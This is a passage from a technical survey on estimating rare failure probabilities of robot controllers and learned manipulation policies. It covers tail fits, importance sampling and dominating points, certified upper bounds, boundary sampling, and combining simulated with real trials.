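Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this does not mean an equal reduction in overall risk. In their earlier training runs, both methods ended with about the same CVaR at the 99.9% level. If that is also true of these two networks, the one trained on the tail fit must have large losses in other markets. The other network's CVaR is at least 17.5, because the average over any 0.1% of markets can't exceed the average over the worst 0.1% of losses. If the network trained on the tail fit has an equal CVaR, it is also well above 10.0.

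They also restrict ξ to values between 0 and 0.5, which rules out a tail with a maximum value. For a robot near a physical limit, this would make the estimates too cautious. If the true ξ in the worked example were −0.1, forcing it to 0 and matching the mean excess would raise the estimated CVaR by only 8%, but it would multiply the estimated chance of exceeding 5 by 13.

### Tail fits for simulated robots

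In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained simulated walking and running robots. At each step, a robot that was moving too fast or leaning too far had a 5% chance of a large penalty. Each column of the table compares their method with the best of three other risk-averse methods. Results are averaged over five trained policies.

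| Robot | Steps beyond the limit, tail fit | Steps beyond the limit, best other | Total reward, tail fit | Total reward, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6% | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1% | 257 | 374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 14.8% | 173 | 588 |

The robots trained with the tail fit stayed within the limit far more often, though two of them earned considerably less reward. When the Walker2d exceeded its limit, it did so by about twice as much as with the other methods. These results are evidence of more cautious behaviour, but they don't show whether the fitted tail was right. The fit used values drawn from the upper end of a neural network's prediction of future costs, not rollouts directly, so it could smooth that prediction but not account for a risk missing from it.

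*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the fit to set a safety margin. It requires the average cost of a rollout, plus a high percentile of the fitted excess above that average, to stay below a limit of 25. Robots incurred costs for hitting obstacles, leaving a permitted area or moving too fast. Over ten million training steps and six repetitions per task, the average cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there. On a score that combines reward with the share of rollouts over the limit, the method came first in seven of eight tasks, though sometimes very narrowly. With a constant margin instead of the fitted one, the robots still kept to the limit but earned less reward, so adapting the margin to the data seems to help.

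The evidence that the fitted tail was accurate is much weaker. Gao and colleagues show that a generalised Pareto curve matches the training costs better than a normal curve. But they set the threshold at the average cost, so the comparison includes many ordinary rollouts, and a better match than the normal curve doesn't establish that the far tail is right. They also report good training results in one task with only ten costs per fit, where the standard error of the shape parameter ξ would be about 0.3, so a margin can apparently be useful even when the estimated shape is inaccurate.

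Gao and colleagues also reuse costs from earlier versions of a policy, multiplying each cost by how much more likely the new policy is to take the same action. This works for estimating an average, but fitting a tail requires keeping the original costs and changing their weights. If an action is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, a cost of 30 enters the fit as 36, even if no rollout ever cost that much. Gao and colleagues show that the extra data make the fits vary less, which helps training but doesn't make the fits correct. To test the tail, they could freeze a trained policy, run it many thousands of times, and count how many costs exceed the fitted percentile.

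## Samplers that miss a way of failing, and bounds that allow for it

A tail fit cannot account for a kind of failure that never appears in the ordinary rollouts. Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure, even when it produces thousands of failures, because it finds them only where the proposal distribution samples. For example, the policy-gradient proposal pushed a pendulum over on only one side, and a tester without a reference value would have had no reason to suspect that the resulting estimates were too low.

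### A small error around the wrong number

If the standard normal variable from before fails both above 4 and below −3.8, the two probabilities are 3.17 × 10^-5 and 7.23 × 10^-5, so p is 1.04 × 10^-4. A tester who knows only about the first failure draws 10,000 values from N(4, 1) and, as before, gets an estimate near 3.17 × 10^-5 with a standard error of 2%. The true value is more than three times as high, over 100 standard errors from the estimate.

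The estimate is still unbiased, because very rare, enormous overestimates make the average over all possible runs correct. A draw from N(4, 1) falls below −3.8 about three times in 10^15, so at one draw per second the tester would wait about ten million years for the first one. That draw would have a weight of at least 1.2 × 10^10, which would raise the estimated probability from a run of 10,000 draws to over a million. These overestimates also make the true relative error about 22 million percent. The tester measures 2% because the measured error depends only on the draws that occurred.

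The usual checks don't detect the second kind of failure. The effective sample size of the failing draws is about 1,800, which is large enough. Repeating the run with new random numbers gives nearly the same estimate. The average weight of all the draws should be 1 and usually comes out well below that, but it would also do so if failures occurred only above 4. Every draw and outcome in the run would have been the same if the second kind of failure did not exist, so no calculation based on the run can reveal it.

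Plain Monte Carlo would be more informative here, since 10,000 ordinary draws have a 52% chance of including at least one failure below −3.8. For much rarer failures, that check would need too many draws to be practical.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its example, a failure occurs when the variable is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the sampler draws from N(γ, 1). As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the estimate settles at the probability of the upper region alone. A longer version of the paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), shows that, with high probability, the square of the measured relative error grows only in proportion to γ.

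### Dominating points

*Large deviations theory* describes how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink and the most likely form such an event takes. It also indicates where a proposal distribution has to place its samples.

Suppose the base distribution is a standard normal one in any number of dimensions, and the proposal is the same bell curve moved to a failing point a. The weight of a draw x is then

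w(x) = exp(−|a|²/2) · exp(−a·(x − a)).

The second factor depends on which side of a plane x lies. The plane passes through a and is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. If x is beyond the plane, a·(x − a) is positive and the second factor is less than 1. If x is on the origin's side, the second factor can be enormous. In the example, a is 4 and a failure at −3.8 has a second factor of exp(31.2).

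If a is the most probable failure, the first factor is usually within a modest multiple of p. So when all failures lie beyond the plane, no weight is much larger than p, and the variance stays limited. When some failures lie on the near side, the proposal needs another bell curve to cover them. The *dominating points* are a smallest set of failing points such that every failure lies beyond the plane of at least one of them. Each is the most probable failure beyond its own plane, so it is roughly a locally most likely way to fail.

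If a proposal has a bell curve at every dominating point, and some further conditions hold, the number of draws needed for a given accuracy is guaranteed to grow only as a power of log(1/p). In the example, the dominating points are 4 and −3.8. Splitting 10,000 draws equally between bell curves at these two points gives a relative error of 2.3%, and the estimates now centre on the right value.

A convex failure region has one dominating point, but if every scenario outside a ball around the origin fails, every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how to find dominating points when a trained predictor defines the failure region. The method finds the most probable failing point, removes everything beyond that point's plane, and repeats the search on what remains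 until no failing points are left. For common types of neural network, the region has flat faces, so standard optimisation software can carry out each search exactly.

### Replacing the estimate with an upper bound

A tester with a black-box simulator has no formula for the failure region. A classifier trained on rollouts can approximate it, but even a small error might make it miss a dominating point. Arief and colleagues therefore make sure that the classifier errs only by treating safe scenarios as failures.

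To achieve this, they assume that the failure region is *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that making any part of a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe. Suppose a scenario has two numbers, gust strength and slope steepness, and a robot stays upright with a gust of 2 on a slope of 3. Under the assumption, it must also stay upright with any weaker gust on any gentler slope, so one safe rollout proves a whole rectangle of scenarios safe.

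The method, Deep-PrAE for short, has these steps:

1. Collect scenarios by any method that produces some failures, run them, and label each one safe or failing.
2. Combine the rectangles of all the safe scenarios. Everything outside them might fail.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe from failing scenarios, then shift its cutoff until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles.
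4. Find all the dominating points of the region that the network classifies as failing.
5. Draw new scenarios from bell curves centred on those points, and add up the weights of the draws that the network classifies as failing.

The result estimates the probability of a region that contains every real failure, so on average the estimate is at least p. The last step needs no simulation, because the network's output determines what counts as a failure. The same reasoning in reverse gives a lower bound, since if a scenario fails, every more extreme one fails too.

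Using the rectangles directly, without the network, would create unnecessary dominating points, because their combined outline looks like a staircase with many corners. In a two-dimensional example with two real dominating points, the staircase had 64 and the network's region had two.

### What the guarantee assumes

With any chosen level of confidence, the estimate is at most a chosen fraction below p. The number of draws needed again grows only as a power of log(1/p). If the classifier is poor, the bound still holds but is looser.

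The guarantee holds only if the failure region is monotone and the tester knows which direction is more extreme for every number in the scenario. The first version also requires a normal base distribution with a known mean and covariance. The longer version allows other distributions whose tails fall off at least exponentially, if the tester can write down the functions used in the search for dominating points. That search must also run to completion. Each scenario must always have the same outcome. If the controller or the simulator adds chance events during the run, one safe rollout no longer proves that the scenario, or any milder one, is safe.

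### Against cross-entropy and splitting

In the two-dimensional example, the failure probability is as low as 4.1 × 10^-24. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported error was below 5% in most cases. Multilevel splitting was 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE took its first 10,000 scenarios from the same cross-entropy run, drew another 20,000, and still gave upper and lower bounds on the correct sides of the true value. However, the sampling error of its upper bound was about 40%. Cross-entropy with two bell curves also gave good estimates, but a tester does not usually know that two are needed.

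In another of their examples, the behaviour measure misleads both older methods. The failures fill two circles, a large one whose nearest point is 4 units from the origin and a small one whose nearest point is 4.5 units away. With a standard deviation of 1, the nearest point of the large circle is about eight times as probable. But the measure changes smoothly on the way from the origin to the small circle and hardly at all on the way to the large one, where the score gets slightly worse until about the last 0.06 units. Both cross-entropy and splitting therefore concentrate on the small circle, and their estimates are much too low. The same problem could arise in testing a robot if near misses lead up to one kind of failure but not to a more common kind.

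Adding more bell curves doesn't always solve the problem. Arief and colleagues ran cross-entropy with 25, 50 and 75 bell curves to estimate p for the region outside a five-dimensional ball, where it is around 10^-8. The estimates improved but remained too low, again with small reported errors. Deep-PrAE found between 49 and 153 dominating points, depending on its network size, and its estimates stayed above the true value. For a random walk that crosses a high level within ten steps, Deep-PrAE's bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

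In the driving test, one car follows another for 60 seconds. The lead driver changes acceleration at random every four seconds, so 15 numbers define each scenario, and the Intelligent Driver Model controls the car behind. Plain Monte Carlo found no crash in 10,000 rollouts. Splitting and cross-entropy with a single bell curve gave stable estimates, but they were lower than those from cross-entropy with 64 bell curves and from a Deep-PrAE variant that runs the simulator on the final draws. Arief and colleagues conclude that the splitting and single-curve estimates were too low. This is plausible, since missing failure regions lowers an estimate, but the true crash rate is unknown.

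They also say that 1,000 rollouts are enough to check whether the crash rate is below 10^-8 with a relative error of about 1%. The 1% is the error in calculating the bound, not the gap between the bound and the crash rate.

### The price of the bound

In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) measured how far the bound lies above p and proposed two alternatives. One collects the first-stage scenarios in batches, each near the dominating points found so far, which tightens the bound. The other, *Deep IS*, uses the network only to place the bell curves, then runs the real system on the final draws and returns an ordinary importance-sampling estimate instead of a bound.

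They compared the methods on two problems. In the first, one car cuts in front of the tested car while another follows close behind, and the distances and speeds over nine seconds make up 120 random numbers. The second, high-dimensional problem is to estimate how often MicronNet, a trained classifier, misclassifies traffic-sign images with noise added to every pixel. The table gives the number of samples needed for a relative error of 20% (driving) or 10% (signs), and the ratio of each result to a reference value.

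| Method | Driving: samples | Driving: ratio | Signs: samples | Signs: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 431,000 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep IS | 179,000 | 1.01 | 419,000 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 32,000 | 5.33 | 118,000 | 14.26 |
| Upper bound, in batches | 40,000 | 2.49 | 199,000 | 9.54 |

The bounds need the fewest samples partly because the permitted error is a percentage of the bound, which is larger than the true crash rate. This car crashes once in 50,000 runs, but its bound is about one in 9,000. Judged by that bound, it would fail a requirement of at most one crash in 20,000 runs, which it easily meets. Bounds are also a poor way to compare two similar controllers, because the better controller may have the looser bound. This was one reason for developing Deep IS.

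The looseness is hard to remove in high dimensions. For the staircase version, the theoretical upper bound on the share of safe scenarios mistaken for failures shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of first-stage rollouts and d is the number of dimensions. Halving this bound in 15 dimensions takes about 33,000 times as many rollouts.

The ratios of 1.01 and 1.02 for Deep IS suggest more accuracy than the evidence supports, because the reference values come from a million plain runs. For driving, those runs would contain about 20 crashes, which gives the reference a relative error of over 20%. For the signs, where p is about 2 × 10^-6, they would contain about two errors. The network that places the bell curves is also less impressive than it sounds. It predicted with 96.5% accuracy whether MicronNet would classify an undisturbed image correctly, but MicronNet is right on 98.7%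 of the benchmark's images, so always answering "correct" would do better on an ordinary mixture of images.

Deep IS has no protection against missed failures either. In the sign test, finding 100 dominating points took 72 hours, and Arief and colleagues stopped there although they believed many more existed.

### When a missed point does no harm

Stopping early may be less serious than the theory suggests. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that variance is too strict a test of a proposal. Four of them had also worked on Deep-PrAE.

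Suppose the normal variable fails above 4 or below −8, and the tester draws from N(4, 1). The lower region has a probability of only 6 × 10^-16, so leaving it out hardly changes the failure probability p. But with 10,000 draws, the true relative standard error is about 530,000%, because a draw from the lower region would have an enormous weight. No tester will ever see such a draw, so in practice the estimate is right to within about 2%.

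Bai and colleagues therefore propose a criterion, *probabilistic efficiency*, that ignores the variance. An estimator meets it if the estimate is close to p with high probability, using a number of draws that does not grow exponentially as the failure gets rarer. They prove that, under standard conditions, a proposal that covers only the most probable dominating points meets this criterion.

In one experiment, they estimated how often a ten-step random walk crosses a high level, a problem with ten dominating points. With 10,000 draws, a proposal centred on the most probable point gave (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10^-8, and one that covered all ten gave (9.23 ± 1.12) × 10^-8, with margins showing 95% confidence intervals. Covering all ten points more than doubled the uncertainty. In another experiment, they added noise to images of handwritten digits and estimated the misclassification rate. Finding the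 first 100 dominating points took a week, but proposals with 1 to 41 points gave practically the same rate. The rates also agreed with plain Monte Carlo at the noise levels where ten million draws produced enough errors to compare.

This argument does not justify the estimate in the opening example, which missed the more probable point, −3.8. Even a proposal centred on −3.8 alone would give an estimate 30% too low. The proof concerns what happens as failures become ever rarer. If both thresholds were twice as far out, at 8 and −7.6, leaving out the upper region would make the estimate only 4% too low.

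The tester also must know which point is most probable. An exact search through a known region finds it first, but a search through a black box may miss it, as in the example of the two circles. Bai and colleagues consider it safer to cover every dominating point when feasible.

### Learned controllers

Both driving controllers in these tests follow simple hand-written rules. In the car-following test, crashes happen because the lead car brakes harder than the tested car can. At the weakest setting, the tested car can brake at only 2 m/s². Harder braking by the lead car should usually make a crash more likely. To check this, Arief and colleagues plotted the crashes for pairs of the first five random numbers while keeping the other 13 constant, and the crash regions looked monotone.

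The sign classifier is the only learned system among their driving-related tests, and more noise in one pixel could easily turn a wrong answer into a right one. The upper bound was still above the estimated error rate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. He and colleagues did not calculate such a bound for the learned policies they tested in 2026.

Learned controllers may well violate the monotonicity assumption, which rules out passing a difficult test and failing an easier one. Most of Li and colleagues' autopilots did exactly that. For the walking Go2, a higher bump may generally be worse, but neither moving the bump closer nor moving it farther away is always worse. Arief and colleagues suggest training a map to a latent space in which the failures are monotone, though they haven't built one.

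Before relying on the bound, a tester can look for violations of its assumption by taking scenarios in which the controller succeeded, making every disturbance milder, and running them again. A single failure disproves the assumption, but even many successes only make it more plausible.

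## Robot arms: policies that still fail often

Many learned robot arms fail so often that finding a failure takes no special method. In the RoCUS study, one arm controller missed more than 85% of its targets, and much newer controllers still fail often. Many of these newer controllers are *vision-language-action policies* (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

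*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen current policies on 8,000 simulated cases taken from harder versions of LIBERO, a standard set of arm tasks. The best policy, MolmoAct2, failed in 19.7% of cases and the weakest, SmolVLA, in 73.9%. When one thing changed during the task, such as the position of the target or the camera, their failure rates rose to 33.1% and 85.0%.

Each case runs twice, and the second run repeats the first one's actions until the moment of the change. With the change, MolmoAct2 failed 1,336 cases it otherwise solved and solved 264 it otherwise failed, so its success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points. Pairing the runs gives this difference a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 for two independent sets of 8,000 runs.

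At a failure rate of 20%, plain Monte Carlo needs only 400 rollouts to estimate the rate with a relative error of 10%, and splitting would not help even in the ideal case. A tester can therefore spend most of the budget finding out which conditions cause the failures.

### Trials spread evenly over the conditions

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) searches for failures in simulated pick-and-place with two arms, a Franka Panda with a two-fingered gripper and a UR5e with a suction gripper. Eight parameters describe each Franka scenario: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, centre of mass and location, the error in the arm's joint positions, and the number of obstacles.

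Kim chose the continuous values by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are trials and puts exactly one trial in each slice. With four trials and two parameters, each row and each column of a four-by-four grid contains one trial. Ordinary random draws would leave some rows empty and put several trials in others. Latin hypercube sampling guarantees an even spread for each parameter separately, but not for combinations of parameters. With eight parameters, 10,000 trials are only about as dense as a grid with three values per parameter, which has 6,561 points.

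In 10,000 trials each, the Franka succeeded 33.3% of the time and the UR5e 74.3%, but their tests differed. Kim did not vary friction, size or shape for the UR5e, and gave it smaller joint errors and fewer obstacles, although its heaviest objects weighed 3 kg, compared with the Franka's 2 kg. All the UR5e's failures were missed grasps, whereas the Franka also dropped objects, hit obstacles and ran out of time.

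### A formula for where failure begins

Kim then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept the part of the range where the Franka succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Kim ran another 10,000 Franka trials within these narrower ranges, with extra trials for heavy, slippery objects. The success rate in these trials was 63.9%.

The box only roughly follows the boundary between success and failure. A bin can average 50% success because the arm nearly always succeeds in half of the bin's scenarios and nearly always fails in the rest. Kim reports 31.1% coverage of the 30–70% zone and calls it a moderate improvement, although uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges should have given about 40%.

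From all 20,000 Franka trials, Kim fitted the chance of success P to friction μ and mass m in kilograms:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm.

At P = 1/2 the left side is zero, which gives the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The formula puts the boundary at a friction of 0.43 for a 100 g object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for 1 kg, which does not match the formula.) Above about 1.4 kg, the boundary exceeds 1.2, the highest friction in the trials.

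A 50% success rate is also far too low for a factory, and Kim's deployment test requires at least 92%. Yet Kim recommends limits for the Franka of friction above 0.49, joint errors below 0.01 radians and mass below 0.94 kg, and the first two are the values at which the overall success rate is 50%. According to the fitted formula, which averages over the joint errors in the trials, the arm needs friction of about 1.1 to reach 92% with a 100 g object. With a 500 g object, it needs more friction than any Kim tested.

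The curve also depends on how Kim sampled the other six parameters. For example, the second stage always included at least one obstacle. A different mix of obstacles and joint errors would change the curve even if the arm behaved the same way.

Kim also fitted a risk model with more parameters. Given one failed and one successful trial, it assigns the higher risk to the failed one 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4% after the first stage. Kim credits the boundary trials, but the second stage also doubled the data. For 20,000 evenly spread trials, Kim cites the same 75.4% that the first 10,000 gave, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the boundary trials or from the extra data.

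### Why the boundary gives neither a rate nor an extreme

The Franka failed in 66.7% of the first 10,000 trials, 36.1% of the second 10,000 and 51.4% of both together. The pooled rate reflects a mixture of scenarios that arose only because Kim ran equally many trials in each stage. A tester could correct it by weighting the trials. For example, if the box holds a fifth of the scenarios under P0, the pooled trials inside the box need a weight of 1/3 and those outside it a weight of 2. But if P0 is the even spread that Kim chose, the first stage alone estimates the failure rate with a relative error of 0.7%.

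Boundary sampling also avoids the conditions in which the robot is reliable enough to be useful. If an arm succeeds in 99% of attempts in one scenario and 99.999% in another, the second stage would treat the two alike, because both are far outside the 30–70% zone. Boundary sampling also avoids scenarios in which the arm almost always fails, which may include the most violent collisions. A success rate near 50% shows that the outcome is uncertain but doesn't measure how severe a failure would be. To find the most extreme behaviour, the tester would need a measure of severity, such as impact force, and a search that favours high values.

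### The learned policies in ROBOGATE

Kim used a scripted controller for all these trials. The learned policies, seven VLA entries, ran only on a separate list of 68 fixed scenarios, where all failed every time. The scripted controller succeeded in all 68, although it failed in two thirds of the Franka's evenly spread trials. A fixed list can evidently be much easier than the range of conditions it is meant to represent.

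One of the seven, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO tasks in the simulator MuJoCo. Kim attributes its 0% success rate in the simulator Isaac Sim to differences in rendering, physics and scenes. Kim rules out a fault in the test set-up because the scripted controller worked, but a scripted controller can work without camera images, so its success does not show that the images and the conversion of the network's outputs into movements were correct. GR00T takes images from two cameras, while Kim describes a single screen-capture camera. For SmolVLA, which collided in 66 of the 68 scenarios, Kim suspects a mismatch in the scale of the movements.

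### A boundary search for VLA policies

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched for scenarios in which three vision-language-action (VLA) policies fail often but not always. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, and some colours. It runs the policy four times in each scenario and scores the scenario by the share of runs that fail. If all four runs fail, the scenario scores zero, because Zhao and colleagues want successful runs from which the policy can learn.

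With only four runs, the selection is rough. A scenario in which the policy fails 95% of the time produces both successes and failures in 18.5% of four-run attempts, and so does one in which it fails 5% of the time. If the policy fails once in 1,000 runs, the figure is 0.4%.

To keep the scenarios varied, Q-DEG sorts them into a grid by the policy's internal activations at the start of a run, and favours scenarios that fill new cells or raise the failure rate in filled ones. The failure rates of one policy, π0.5, show how much the choice of scenarios matters, although the two teams may have used different trained versions of it.

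| Scenarios | Failure rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO-Spatial tasks | 1.6% |
| LIBERO-MAX, no change during the task | 20.3% |
| LIBERO-MAX, one change | 34.3% |
| Mixed-result scenarios from small random changes | 22.6% |
| Mixed-result scenarios from a search for failures only | 45.0% |
| Mixed-result scenarios from Q-DEG | 62.0% |

The last three rows are search results, not estimates of failure probability under any P0, but such results are useful for repairing a policy. After Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on its own successful runs from the Q-DEG search, its failure rate fell from 62.0% to 18.2% on Q-DEG scenarios held out of training, but rose from 1.6% to 4.4% on the standard tasks.

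### Searching without running the robot

Even four runs per scenario are expensive on a real arm. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, used reinforcement learning to search for failures among runs they had already recorded. They first ran a learned policy under various changes of lighting, colour and object, and labelled each run as a success or a failure. They then trained a network to turn the image and a short description into 512 numbers. Besides an ordinary classification loss, the training minimises

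Σ d (pairs with the same outcome) + Σ max(0, m − d) (pairs with different outcomes),

where d is the distance between two runs and m a chosen margin. This pulls failures towards failures and pushes them away from successes. A reinforcement-learning agent then proposes points in the 512-dimensional space. The nearest recorded run determines whether a point counts as a failure, which earns a reward, or as a success, which costs a penalty. The reward is smaller for points far from any recorded run, and the agent loses reward for repeating itself.

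Sagar and colleagues tested the agent on 500 pairs, each with one failure and one success, and checked whether it rated the failure as riskier. It was right for 82.3% of pairs when the task was lifting an object, 84.0% for a task called Square and 76.0% for pick-and-place. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model of the time, averaged 54.3% even with five worked examples. On 21 variations that the agent had not seen, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% depending on the task.

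The search cannot confirm a new failure, because it takes every outcome from a recorded run. If a policy fails in an unusual condition surrounded by recorded successes, the agent receives a penalty for going there. Sagar and colleagues interpret the agent's preferences as failure likelihoods, but an agent trained to collect reward may keep returning to one condition where the policy reliably fails. Ranking failures correctly doesn't show that their probabilities are right, and the method doesn't account for how common each condition is in use.

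Training a lifting policy on the failures that the agent ranked highest raised the policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, using 1.3 GB of data. Training on all known failures used 9.0 GB and raised accuracy to only 85.5%.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated runs with a few pairs, in which a real robot and a simulated one attempt the same scenario. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

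(average simulated score over N extra runs) + (average of real minus simulated score over n pairs).

Suppose the simulated arm succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra runs. In 60 pairs of simulated and real runs, the simulated arm succeeds 51 times and the real one 42 times, a difference of 15 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 80% gives a corrected success rate of 65%. If the pairs and the extra runs come from the same distribution of scenarios, the simulated averages cancel, so the estimate is right on average however wrong the simulator is.

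The correction has a sampling error of its own. If real and simulated scores have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is

2(1 − ρ)v/n + v/N.

Real trials alone give v/n. Even with unlimited simulation, this correction therefore helps only if ρ is above one half.

Badithela and colleagues tested this combination of real and simulated trials on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, which they recreated in the simulator from photographs. They first evaluated a policy trained only to pick up a tomato. They scored it on 60 objects both in the real world and in simulation, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average real score from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. This took over 25% fewer hardware trials than reaching the same width with real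 trials alone. Each object's real score was the average of five attempts, so the 60 pairs required 300 physical runs.

For a second policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of its four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The remaining positions were easier, and the simulator could not predict the small differences in the real arm's performance.

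*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same paired correction to fine-grained manipulation, and *X4Val* (2026) builds on it by also using simulated data that have no matching real trial.

### Why the correction breaks down for rare failures

If the real arm fails once in 10,000 attempts, 60 pairs of real and simulated trials have a 0.6% chance of including a real failure. Usually neither arm fails in any pair, so the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulator's own failure rate. A valid confidence interval would reveal the problem, since 60 real trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

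Adding pairs reduces the error very slowly. With ρ = 0.72 and p = 10^-4, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 560,000 pairs, compared with a million real trials without the simulator. Even that correlation would be hard to achieve, because if the real and simulated arms fail equally rarely, ρ is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces in the same scenarios.

Choosing the real trials more carefully could reduce the number needed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for camera viewpoint, table height and object position, using at most 100 trials. For rare failures, a tester could choose the pairs of simulated and real trials by importance sampling and weight the differences between their results. But a proposal distribution learned in the simulator would seldom select scenarios in which only the real arm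 fails, which are the ones the correction is meant to account for.

### Importance sampling on a learned arm

Few studies apply rare-event methods to learned manipulation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives two examples of fields where importance sampling has attracted attention, autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance. As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply multilevel splitting to a learned manipulation policy. The only 2026 use of importance sampling in this area that is easy to find is the set of 50 banana trials by He and colleagues.

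In simulation, He and colleagues counted the failures of their learned arms directly. They ran 25,000 rollouts per task, and the arms failed in a few per cent of them, so the estimated failure rates have relative errors of a few per cent. Over 17 rounds of training on risky scenarios, the average failure rate for stacking cubes and inserting pegs fell from 5.8% to 2.1%.

For the physical arm, they trained a second policy on demonstrations from scenarios predicted to be high-risk, and let it take over from the original policy in risky scenes. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. The 50 trials gave an interval about as narrow as 190 ordinary trials would have given.

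That gain is only as trustworthy as the risk score. A single network, trained on 99 labelled runs, produced the score used to choose the demonstrations, decide when to switch policies and select the test scenarios. If the network rates some kind of failure as safe, the training neglects it, the second policy does not take over, and the 50 trials seldom include it. Fifty further trials drawn at random would be a useful check. If the true failure rate is 3.7%, they should contain about two failures, and six or more would occur only about 1% of the time.
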